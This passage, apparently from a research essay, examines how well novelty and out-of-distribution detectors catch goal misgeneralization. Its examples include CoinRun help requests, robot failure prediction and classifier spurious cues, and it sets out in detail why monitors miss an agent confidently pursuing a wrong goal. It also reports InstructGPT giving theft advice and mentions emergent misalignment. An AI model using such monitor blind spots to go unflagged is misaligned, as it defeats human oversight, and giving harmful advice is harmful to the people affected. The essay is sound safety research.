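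Both comparison policies did far better than the random baseline and all seven scores, so the scores had a lot of room for improvement. The comparison policies also outperformed the supervisor playing alone on the levels it had trained for, which is possible because a combination can use whichever agent is better at a given moment.

They reached this performance in different ways, as the rates at which they asked for help show.

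| Input to the comparison policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the screen image used the coin as its trigger for making requests. It made them sparingly, at a rate of 11.4%, which means four or five requests if a coin is in view for 40 frames. This result shows that the coin is large enough to detect, and that the frames contain enough information for a network to time its requests well if training rewards it for doing so.

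The policy that received the agent's features asked for help mostly near ledges, and its requests did not seem to depend on the coin's position. Many of the coins in these levels were on ledges, so help with a jump there often led to the coin, and the policy could again perform well without detecting it.

The figures fit this account only loosely. If coins are often on ledges and the policy's requests occur near ledges, we would expect more requests with a coin present, but there were fewer than half as many as without one. Perhaps the requests tended to occur as the agent approached a ledge, before the coin came into view, or perhaps most ledges had no coin.

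### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That would explain why the uncertainty scores and the feature version of Deep SVDD missed it, since all six use the penultimate layer or the logits computed from it.

The comparison with the screen-image policy supports their view. Both comparison policies had the same training and the same incentive to find the coin, but only the one with the screen image learned to use it. Coin information was therefore at least harder to extract from the features than from the image. This doesn't show that the information was absent from the features, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was.

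The experiment used only the penultimate layer. An earlier layer of the CoinRun network might still represent the coin, just as a layer about halfway through the maze network tracked the cheese.

A policy's input may also contain information that the policy ignores. Training rewarded the second comparison policy for reaching coins, and the policy found a good strategy based on ledges. Once that strategy worked, using a faint coin signal may have added too little reward for the policy to learn to do it.

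The policy's own request rates also show that the features differ somewhat between frames with a coin and frames without. Its only input was the features. If their distribution had been identical in both groups of frames, it would have asked at the same rate in both. The gap implies a total variation distance of at least

$$0.134-0.061=0.073.$$

Because of this difference, the two rates cannot show that the features carry no information about whether a coin is present. But the difference doesn't prove that the network represents the coin itself, since it could come entirely from the scenery. Frames with a coin may show different platforms from frames without one.

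A direct probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, would settle much of this. The game's internal state can supply the labels, since it records whether the coin is in view in each frame and where. Researchers would train one probe per layer on some levels and test it on others. They should report AUROC instead of accuracy, because if only 10% of frames contain a coin, a probe that always predicts "no coin" is 90% accurate.

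Scenery could mislead a probe too, if coins tend to appear in certain kinds of place. Paired frames avoid this. The researchers would draw the same frame twice, once with the coin (x₊) and once without it (x₋), and compare the features:

$$\delta=f(x_+)-f(x_-).$$

If δ is zero for every pair, that layer does not represent the coin, and no detector that uses only that layer can respond to it. Otherwise, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ measures the coin's effect relative to ordinary variation, on the scale that a Mahalanobis detector uses. Here Σ is the covariance of the features on training frames.

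The result would also indicate what to repair.

| Result of the probe | What to change |
|---|---|
| The coin has a large effect on the penultimate layer | The novelty score, since the information was available to it |
| The coin has a large effect only on earlier layers | The layer that the detector uses |
| The coin has a tiny effect on every layer | The scaling of the score, or the agent's training |
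| The coin has no effect on any layer | The input: use frames or a separate encoder |

A failed probe would be less conclusive than a zero δ, because a simple classifier may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. The probe also can't be used to detect unforeseen failures. Training it requires labelled frames with coins in unusual places, so its designers must already know what to look for.

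### When the supervisor keeps control

A follow-up project by Pavel Czempin, Tu Trinh and others covers CoinRun and the maze tests. Plaut summarizes the CoinRun results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. The main change is that the supervisor now keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Plaut is most interested in high-stakes uses, where a supervisor should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial.

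There is also a new baseline, which decides at random at the start of each level whether the supervisor will play it. If the supervisor plays a share p of the levels, the average return is

$$p\,R_{\text{supervisor}}+(1-p)\,R_{\text{agent}},$$

a straight line from the agent's return to the supervisor's. Deep SVDD did not beat this line on either frames or features, and neither did an ensemble method. Two simple methods did best. One was the max-probability score. The other, which Plaut calls the heuristic, asks with a fixed probability q at every step.

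The max-probability score did worse than random requests in the original experiment. Its success here is probably due to the new rule for handing over control. A request at the wall used to hand over control for one move, but now it does so for the whole journey back to the coin. The score can therefore do much better without triggering requests any earlier.

Plaut describes the heuristic as reasoning that if you have worked on a task for a while without solving it, you should probably ask for help. It has no clock, but it has this effect because the chance that the agent has asked by step t is

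$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

At q = 0.002, the agent hands over about 15% of levels that would otherwise last 80 steps and 86% of those that would last the full 1,000. The heuristic therefore directs help towards levels where the agent is stuck.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The average returns in Plaut's chart lie roughly between 8.2 and 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent must collect the coin in about four levels out of five, presumably often by running into it. Suppose that it succeeds in 80% of levels after 80 steps each, and waits at the wall until time runs out in the other 20%. With q = 0.002, the supervisor takes over in about 29% of levels, including 86% of those that the agent would have failed. The baseline that decides at the start could hand over the same share of levels, but it would rescue only 29% of the failures. (The step counts are illustrative.)

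In the chart, only about 14 percentage points separate the lowest returns from the highest, so the ranking depends on a small share of the levels. Plaut considers all the methods moderately successful at best.

### Elapsed time as a novelty score

Time on a level is itself a measure of novelty. Let T be the number of steps that the trained agent needed on a training level. A detector could score step t by

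$$s(t)=-\log P_{\text{train}}(T\ge t),$$

which rises as fewer training levels lasted that long. Every frame at the wall may look ordinary, but still being in the level at step 300 is unusual if nearly all training levels ended by step 150. The score needs neither the pixels nor the agent's features, so it works even if the network has discarded the coin.

A detector that counts steps can't flag a level as unusual until the agent has spent longer than usual on it. Suppose that a typical level takes 80 steps, that 99% end within 150, and that the coin is halfway along. The agent runs past the coin at about step 40 and reaches the wall at step 80. With a false positive rate of 1% per level, the alarm goes off at about step 150, roughly 110 steps after the mistake. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but an alarm at step 40 would interrupt almost every level, including those with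 the coin in its usual place.

In CoinRun the delay is acceptable because reaching the wall does no harm and the agent still has hundreds of steps to go back. Plaut stresses that the heuristic works only for this reason and proposes a version of the game in which the character dies when it reaches the wrong goal. Based on the figures above, an agent using the heuristic would have asked for help before reaching the wall in only about 15% of levels. An agent that achieves a harmful goal in the usual amount of time would never trigger an alarm based on elapsed time.

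Plaut attributes the failure of the more sophisticated detectors to the fact that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those usually studied in out-of-distribution detection. The raw-frame results are consistent with this explanation. For detectors that use the agent's features, success also depends on what information the network has kept from the image.

These results do not contradict the general idea of asking for help in unfamiliar states. Plaut describes a theorem showing that an agent that follows this rule eventually performs almost as well as its mentor while its rate of requests falls to zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The theorem assumes that what the agent has learned about one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the more they differ, and that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly.

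In CoinRun, the first assumption fails if similarity is measured by pixel distance. Two frames that differ only by a coin on a ledge are very close in pixels, but the agent should jump onto the ledge in one and run on in the other. Plaut leaves open whether standard novelty detectors measure similarity in a way that would satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Nineteen other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, also found that requesting expert help at random was hard to beat. It introduced YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a benchmark with 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games from the Procgen suite and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent trained on one version of an environment has to decide at each step in another version whether to act or let an expert act.

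The benchmark penalizes each step under the expert's control by α times the expert's average reward per step, and the final score combines results for several values of α up to 1. For example, if an expert gets a total reward of 9.5 over 95 steps, its average is 0.1 per step, so at α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.05 for each step it controls.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and none scored best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of them.

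Deep SVDD may have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers used a software library's default settings without further tuning. Their description is also inconsistent. The main text says the agent yields control when an input is far from the centre of the training data, but an appendix says it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would be the reverse. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but if the code also reversed the rule, the comparison would be weak evidence about how well Deep SVDD works.

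Most of the changes between versions are also unlike those that cause goal misgeneralization. The grid puzzles get larger, the video games get harder, and the robot arm has to handle objects with new shapes and colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but the researchers changed its difficulty and did not deliberately move the coin away from the end of the level. These tests mainly measure capability failure, because an agent that struggles in them mostly lacks the skill to do what its designers wanted.

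Logits are better suited to detecting obstacles that leave an agent unsure how to act. An agent facing a gap wider than any in training may well be unsure when to jump, but an agent running past a coin is not unsure what to do. In Climber, a game about reaching higher platforms, the logit scores did as well as a policy trained on the test levels. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the scores' ability to separate new kinds of gap from obstacles that were hard but familiar. That success gives little reason to expect the same scores to detect a misplaced coin.

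The method for choosing thresholds has a similar bias. The designers need a threshold before they have any test levels, so Danesh and colleagues simulate testing on the training levels. An agent with less training stands in for the struggling agent, and the fully trained agent serves as the expert. This worked well in most environments, but the less-trained agent fails because it lacks skill. Simulating goal misgeneralization would require a fully competent agent with the wrong goal, and the designers would have to know which wrong goal to give it.

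Danesh and colleagues trained comparison policies on the test versions of all 19 environments, as Trinh and colleagues had done for CoinRun. In 15 of them, policies whose input included the raw observation did better than policies given only the agent's features or action probabilities, a result that bears directly on what those features contain. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the raw observation is already a compact description of the scene. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract.

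### Detectors that score whole trajectories

Both CoinRun experiments scored one observation or one choice of action at a time. Other detectors use the whole trajectory, so they may catch changes that no single frame reveals. Mittag and colleagues included several of these in OOD-RL-Bench, their LunarLander benchmark.

The faults affect the observations, their timing, the actions or the environment's dynamics. For faults in the observations, the researchers edited a stored run, so the clean and faulty versions were otherwise identical. For faults in the actions or dynamics, they had to rerun the game, because the policy's reaction to the fault changes everything that follows. Several detectors were accurate on distorted observations and sudden changes of regime. Changes in how actions affect the next state were hard to detect, as were the delayed readings discussed earlier.

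A moved coin belongs to none of these categories. Let s₀ be the complete starting state of a level, including the parts that are off screen. For a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau)=P_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first factor, P₀, describes the starting layout, π describes the agent's choices, and the last factor describes the rules of the game. Moving the coin changes only P₀. The network computes its choices as before, and jumping, falling and touching the coin have the same effects. A detector that had learned the rules perfectly and checked only whether the game still followed them would never raise an alarm.

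One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested comes close to such a check. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, draws several predictions from each, and uses the smallest squared error as its score:

$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\rVert^2.$$

Here m indexes the networks and k indexes the predictions from each one. If gravity changes, every prediction is wrong and even the smallest error is large.

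Real prediction models are imperfect, so a misplaced coin might still have some effect when the inputs are CoinRun frames. As the character runs right, new scenery enters at the edge of the screen, and the model has no information about it beforehand. It will fail to predict the coin, but also new platforms and monsters. With the earlier illustrative figures, missing the coin in a prediction adds at most about 19 to the squared error, and missing a platform can easily add more. Once the coin is on screen, the model only has to shift it along with everything else.

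The largest error is likely to come at the wall. Training levels ended there, so a model that predicts the end of a level would first be wrong when the level continues. This signal would come as late as the one from the uncertainty scores.

Another detector in the benchmark, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small deviations over time. If eₜ is the quantity that it monitors, ν its usual average and k a margin for harmless variation, the running total is

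$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

Suppose the usual prediction error is 1, the margin is 0.2, and the alarm goes off when the error beyond that margin totals 6. A fault that raises the error to 1.5 adds 0.3 per step and triggers the alarm after about 20 steps. A coin that raises the error to 1.1 stays within the margin, so it adds nothing however long it remains in view. Reducing the margin would make the detector more sensitive to the coin, but also to any level with slightly unusual scenery.

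The table applies the same reasoning to several of the benchmark's detectors. The last column contains predictions, since Mittag and colleagues did not test these detectors on CoinRun.

| What the detector scores | Changes it suits | Likely response to a misplaced coin |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | Altered physics | Small when the coin appears, larger at the wall |
| Disagreement between several prediction models | Transitions with little training data | Small, since running and jumping are familiar |
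| Running total of a deviation | Lasting faults | Little until the agent is stuck at the wall |
| Statistics over a recent stretch of play | Gradual drift and unusual timing | Ordinary running, then a view that stops scrolling |

The agent's behaviour keeps all these responses small. A policy that ignores the coin still moves right at its usual speed, jumps gaps and avoids monsters, so its run is almost the same as it would be on a level without a coin. Its trajectory looks more ordinary when it retains more of its skills.

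The way the benchmark measures success would hide the value of elapsed time, a signal that did work in CoinRun. Novelty scores can drift during a normal landing, so Mittag and colleagues compare scores after a fault with scores from clean runs at the same time step. This is sensible for sensor faults, because it prevents a detector from doing well just because its score rises in every run. But elapsed time is equal in the two runs at any given step, so as a detector it would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To measure how useful elapsed time is, a test for goal misgeneralization would also have to count how long each run lasts.

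Trajectory detectors look more useful for some other cases of goal misgeneralization, such as the agent that follows a misleading partner past coloured spheres. In training, following a partner almost always led to +1 at the next sphere. With the misleading partner, it repeatedly leads to −1, a shortfall of 2 each time. A CUSUM detector that sums the shortfall at each sphere, minus a margin of 0.5, would add 1.5 per wrong sphere and pass a threshold of 5 at the fourth. It would need access to the rewards during use, which many deployed systems don't have. In CoinRun, even access to rewards would not help in time, because the only reward comes at the coin, and a missing reward is not unusual until the agent reaches the wall.

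## Why novelty and misbehaviour come apart

A detector computes a novelty score from the new input, the training data and, in some cases, the policy's network. Whether the policy is misbehaving also depends on what its designers want, and these sources may not contain that information. Even a perfect novelty detector can therefore miss misbehaviour on familiar inputs and flag novel inputs that the policy handles correctly. Studies of image classifiers, where researchers can count errors and novel inputs separately, show that errors and novelty often occur separately.

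### One frame, two intended goals

Li and colleagues write the novelty score of an input x as s(x, f, D), where f is the trained network and D is the training data. To represent misbehaviour, we need a different function, b(x, f, g), where g is the intended goal. The value of b is 1 if the network's behaviour on x conflicts with g, and 0 otherwise.

In Maze II, a policy trained on yellow lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Suppose two teams ran this experiment, one wanting the policy to collect yellow objects and the other wanting it to collect lines. A yellow line satisfies both teams, so they could use the same levels, rewards and random seed, and get the same network. When that network goes to the gem, it does what the first team wants but misbehaves by the second team's standards. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the policy was meant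 to collect lines. The novelty score is the same for both teams because x, f and D are the same.

Suppose that the policy always goes to the gem and that the alarm goes off on a share q of such frames. Every alarm is false for the team that wants yellow objects and correct for the team that wants lines, so q is both the first team's false positive rate and the second team's recall. A threshold that catches 90% of the second team's failures also interrupts 90% of the first team's good behaviour. A different layer or a better density model can't change this, because the detector receives the same inputs for both teams.

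Guérin and colleagues drew a similar distinction for image classifiers. A perfect error detector flags an image x exactly when the network's label f(x) differs from the correct label Ω(x), so replacing the network changes which images the detector should flag. A perfect novelty detector flags every image from outside the training distribution, whichever network is in use.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a case that resembles Maze II, even though people rarely disagree about the correct label of a photograph. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles could be meant to tell dogs from vehicles or animals from vehicles, and the training labels fit both tasks equally well. Depending on the task, a cat is either a new kind of object that the classifier can't label correctly or an unusual-looking animal that it should accept.

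### Leaving the goal to a person

The best reply to this argument is that an alarm only has to flag ambiguous inputs, and a person can then decide which goal is right. An input is ambiguous if two goals that both fit the training record require different behaviour on it. The Maze II frame is ambiguous, and an alarm would help both teams. The team that wants lines would stop the policy, and the team that wants yellow objects would let it continue after a moment's delay.

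The reply works well in Maze II if the objects are visible. The frame contains new colours and shapes, so a reasonable detector could flag it, and a supervisor who knows what the team wants could answer at once. More generally, the reply works when ambiguous inputs score higher than most others, alarms are rare enough for someone to check, and the answer comes before any harm.

CoinRun fails the first of these conditions. New platforms change the frame more than a misplaced coin does, but only the misplaced coin makes "get the coin" and "move right" conflict.

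A designer also has to decide which goals to consider. Countless strange goals fit the training data, such as getting the coin unless some platform is two pixels higher than any platform in training. If all of these count, every unseen frame is ambiguous and sets off the alarm. To narrow the list, the designer has to judge which differences could matter, because the training data don't determine this.

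The reply also doesn't cover a policy that learned the wrong goal even though its training data ruled that goal out. In the cheese game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training produced a mouse that ran to the corner although the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of training levels. Those levels rewarded reaching the cheese and not the corner, so the corner goal was inconsistent with the training data. An alarm that marked only ambiguous inputs would not go off when the mouse ran past the cheese, even if the alarm worked correctly.

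Finally, the supervisor has to recognize what could go wrong. A novelty score doesn't identify the part of the input that raised it, so a supervisor who receives a flagged CoinRun frame might attribute the flag to an odd background and tell the agent to continue.

### Finding errors and finding novelties

Image classification is the best place to measure the gap, because researchers have the correct labels and can score the same detector on both finding novel images and catching mistakes. In an early study, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector and found that it missed many of the classifiers' mistakes. They also compared six real detectors across 54 combinations of classifier and foreign images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the features that each class had in training and flags anything outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it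 didn't stand out at finding foreign images. A team that chose its detector by its score on a novelty benchmark could easily have passed over Outside-the-Box.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods designed to detect novel inputs were generally poor at detecting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly evaluate the two tasks separately, and argues for testing systems on a mix of familiar and novel inputs, as they would encounter in use.

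Some detectors use the classifier's uncertainty about the label instead of its features. Li and colleagues found that this confuses label uncertainty with unfamiliarity. An ordinary photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp may leave a classifier unsure which label to give. The uncertainty scores separated such images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The detectors also often made the opposite mistake, accepting more than 60% of foreign images on average across 14 networks when thresholds were set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

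### Semantic and superficial change

An image can be new because it shows a new kind of object, such as an unfamiliar tool, or because it shows a familiar kind in a new way, such as a pencil sketch of a dog. Researchers call the first a semantic shift and the second a covariate shift. Many older benchmarks mixed the two, because their new images came from other collections and differed in style as well as content.

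*ImageNet-OOD* separates them. ImageNet-1K is a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, taken from a much larger collection. Yang and colleagues selected 31,807 images of 637 other kinds of object from that collection to keep the style nearly the same. They removed doubtful classes by hand, such as violas, which are almost impossible to tell from violins in a photograph. They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors.

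| Detector | New objects against ordinary photographs | New objects against sketches of familiar objects | Errors against correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max probability | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Max logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

The middle column is below 0.5 throughout, as it was for all nine detectors. They usually scored a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an object the network had never learned. The feature distances were especially sensitive to style. When style was nearly constant, as in the first column, no newer detector beat max probability, the simplest score, by as much as one percentage point.

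The last column counts both new objects and ordinary photographs that the network mislabelled as errors. Max probability did best here, even though max logit was slightly better at finding new objects. Yang and colleagues traced this reversal to the mislabelled photographs, which max logit rated as more familiar. A benchmark for new objects counts those photographs as harmless, so a detector scores better on it by overlooking the network's mistakes.

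Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to raise an alarm, even when the network still recognizes the object. For example, the network recognized an ostrich in a photograph with nearly 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new objects. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but two of the three detectors rated the image as more familiar than only about 61% of the new objects.

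Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Without training data, no image is more familiar than another, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for the new objects, but the detectors rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Part of a novelty score can therefore reflect the image's texture and the network's structure rather than the training data.

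Moving the coin partly resembles a semantic shift because it changes what the policy should do without changing the style of the frame, though the coin is not a new kind of object. New backgrounds and platforms are closer to superficial change. If a CoinRun detector had the same bias as these nine, it would flag harmless new levels more readily than the misplaced coin.

Li and colleagues examined the features of four ImageNet classifiers to find the source of the difficulty. Using the foreign images to choose the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that were best for detecting one collection of foreign images made the detector worse at finding others. Which differences matter depends on what will go wrong, and the training data alone don't provide that information.

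Giving the classifier examples of foreign images helped only when they resembled the foreign images used to test it. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It later rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the two classes it had learned. In another test, training a classifier to give low-confidence predictions for foreign images lowered its accuracy on familiar objects with an altered appearance by more than 10 percentage points.

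### When a classifier relies on a proxy

The closest parallel to a proxy goal in image classification is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right label in training but doesn't determine it. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied such cues in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the Waterbirds dataset. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a fraction r of each kind appears on the matching background of water or land. The background is therefore uninformative when r = 0.5 and matches the bird in 90% of images when r = 0.9.

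The researchers tested a detector on two kinds of foreign image. The first kind showed the spurious cue, a land or water background, without a bird. The second kind included house numbers and indoor scenes, with neither a bird nor that cue. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed, then counted how many foreign images also passed.

| Share of birds on the matching background | Empty landscapes missed | Unrelated images missed |
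|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

Both kinds became harder to detect as the cue became more reliable. The figures for empty landscapes varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the size of the increase in difficulty is uncertain. The detector also missed most of them when the background was uninformative, so reliance on the cue can't be the whole explanation.

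With r at 0.7, the classifier labelled 94% of empty water scenes as waterbirds. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's feature space missed 0.8% of the unrelated images but 69% of the empty landscapes. An ordinary benchmark, with only unrelated images, would have made this detector look almost perfect.

Ming and colleagues also prove that a background alone can produce any level of confidence. They assume that the features follow Gaussian distributions and that the classifier is linear. Let t be the strength of the background cue in an image without a bird, and let 2β be the weight that the classifier gives it. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier's confidence in "waterbird" is

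$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta t}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For β = 1, a cue of strength 2.3 gives 99% confidence, so a detector based on confidence would accept such an image. A detector based on feature distance might still catch it because the features of a bird are missing, but only if the network has kept those features.

In CoinRun, the right wall corresponds to the background and the coin to the bird. An empty water scene is like a frame of the wall with no coin beside it, which the agent reaches after making its mistake. The frame in which the agent runs past the coin is more like a waterbird on land, because the true cue is present and the proxy is absent. Waterbirds with r = 0.9 contains such pictures, and a classifier that relies on the background gets them wrong. But they belong to the training distribution, so the benchmark penalizes a detector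 for flagging them.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to five collections and compared a new detector with 11 existing ones. The new detector starts with the average features of each class and finds the training images that these averages would misclassify. It then computes separate averages for those images, so that waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water can form separate groups. An image's novelty score is its distance to the closest group.

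The new detector had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for the next best, a nearest-neighbour score. It scored 0.988 on Waterbirds but only 0.616 on a dataset of faces, where the classifier identified hair colour, gender was the spurious cue, and the foreign images showed bald men. With the threshold set to allow one kind of error 5% of the time, the other kind still averaged 49% across the five datasets.

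Much of the progress on Waterbirds came from the features. Zohrabi and colleagues used a network pretrained on general photographs, and found that training it further on the bird pictures usually made detection worse. Forming their separate groups also requires some training images in which the cue and the class disagree. The original CoinRun has no levels with misplaced coins, so this kind of detector could not form a group for them.

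### How far this carries over to policies

The structural argument applies unchanged to policies, but the error rates do not. A classifier always mislabels an object if it has no label for that kind of object, whereas a policy can often act well in a new situation. A policy also acts many times, so it may recover from a mistake or make it worse. Max probability is good at finding a classifier's mistakes because many of them are on images where the classifier has low confidence, but a policy with the wrong goal may give its next action a probability close to 1.

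Robot experiments directly test the first of these differences. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) studied robots that had learned from demonstrations to do five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. They altered the tasks in some runs, for example by changing the size of the blocks, and sorted the runs by whether the task was altered and whether the robot succeeded. A detector that measured the distance from familiar features flagged 76% of successful runs.

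Their own method raises an alarm only if two scores are both high over a short period. One measures how unusual the robot's observations are. The other estimates the entropy of several possible action sequences that the policy generates. It stays low if the sequences cluster around a few options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and rises if they don't. The method caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. When either score alone could raise the alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The researchers chose some settings using results from these same tasks, so performance on new tasks may be somewhat worse.

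Requiring both signals is a good way to ignore harmless novelties when failing robots hesitate, but it could miss goal misgeneralization. An agent running confidently past a coin would keep the second score low, which would prevent an alarm even if the coin had raised the first score. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for successful runs under familiar conditions, but they have no such guarantee for catching failures, because that would require examples of failure.

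Novelty scores can be very useful for detecting capability failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), simulated robots' scores rose sharply when a gripper lost hold of an object or a hammer slipped as it passed between arms. These events abruptly change the scene and interrupt what the policy is doing. A robot that smoothly carried the wrong object to the right place would produce no such event.

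A detector can also fail because it relies on a model that responds too weakly to what the agent does. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) analyses detectors that score the predicted result of an action. Suppose that an action differs by an amount d from one seen in a demonstration. The true result then changes by at least md, but the predicted result changes by at most Ld, where L is smaller than m. If the prediction for the demonstrated action was off by ε, the new prediction is off by at least

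$$(m-L)\,d-\varepsilon,$$

while the novelty score rises by at most KLd, where K measures how strongly the score reacts to the prediction. With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 1, the error is at least 0.85 and the score rises by at most 0.1. If the demonstrated action was more than 0.1 below the threshold, there is no alarm. This is the same weakness that affects policy features that have lost the coin, except that here the insensitive network is a model of the world.

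### What false alarms cost

Even a detector with some real ability to find misbehaviour can produce mostly false alarms, because misbehaviour is usually rare. Take 10,000 episodes, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 50 harmful episodes and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Only 50 of the 545 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general, if a share π of episodes is harmful, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

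$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The 545 flagged episodes would include about 50 harmful ones, so a supervisor would have to review about 11 episodes for each harmful one found. This is far better than reviewing 545 episodes at random, which would turn up five or six. But the detector would miss the other 50 harmful episodes, so an episode that raises no alarm would still have about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for all episodes.

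Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct more than improving recall does. With perfect recall and the same false positive rate, 17% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% while keeping the original recall would make about half of them correct.

One way to reduce false alarms is to add examples of harmless novelty to the reference data, as Feng and colleagues suggest for conversations in Swahili. Suppose 400 of the 495 false alarms come from a few harmless kinds of episode, such as levels with a new background. If adding examples of these episodes stops those alarms, the share of alarms that are correct rises to 34%.

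Harmful episodes could also enter the reference data, which would make similar ones look familiar. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the designers add some harmful episodes by mistake, and the detector then misses 30 of the 50 harmful episodes it used to catch.

| Reference data | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 50 | 495 | 9% | 50% |
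| Harmless novelties added | 50 | 95 | 34% | 50% |
| Some harmful episodes added too | 20 | 95 | 17% | 20% |

The total number of alarms falls from 545 to 145 and then to 115. A team that watched only this total would mistake the last drop for a further improvement, although the detector now misses 80 harmful episodes instead of 50.

Goal misgeneralization makes it easy to mislabel episodes as harmless. In CoinRun, the agent often bumps into a misplaced coin while heading right. Designers who judged episodes by their reward would label these levels harmless and add them to the reference data. The detector would then have examples of coins in the middle of a level, and would be less likely to flag levels where the agent runs past one. To avoid this, designers would have to determine whether the agent was pursuing the coin, which is much harder than checking whether it reached the coin.

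Removing known failures from the reference data is safer than adding apparent successes. Guérin and colleagues tried removing them with Outside-the-Box. One of their classifiers mislabelled only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but mislabelled images often had unusual features and stretched the boxes around their classes. Leaving them out raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

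The gain could be larger for a policy that fails on a substantial part of its training data. In the earlier maze example, the detector could flag at most 20% of the failures because its threshold allowed so few alarms on training levels. Designers have the reward for every training level, so they could leave out the levels where the finished policy did badly when fitting the detector and setting the threshold. That would remove the 20% limit, but the detector would still need a score that responds to whatever distinguishes those levels from the rest.

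## Language models and conversations that resemble the training data

Researchers have tested novelty detectors on many kinds of bad behaviour in language models, most of which aren't clearly goal misgeneralization. They also disagree about whether anyone has shown goal misgeneralization in a language model.

### Have language models learned wrong goals?

In 2022, Shah and colleagues offered two examples of goal misgeneralization in language models. Plaut wrote in 2026 that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated it only in video games. He would like to see it studied in language models because it could do direct harm there.

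In one case, Gopher asked a redundant question before working out a simple sum. This fits the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization, but a sceptic could reply that nobody trained Gopher on the task. The ten examples were in the prompt, the network's weights never changed, and the redundant question may only copy the format of the examples. Because the definition covers only behaviour, it doesn't distinguish copying a format from pursuing a goal.

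The other was InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that the tuning data contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers, the feedback was wrong, and the model's behavior was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues consider the case unclear.

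*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes both goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment as models generalizing in unintended ways. In emergent misalignment, tuning a model on a narrow kind of data, such as bad advice, makes it misbehave much more broadly. The resemblance is loose, because developers who tune a model on bad advice are teaching it bad behaviour, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the feedback is correct.

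### Always option A

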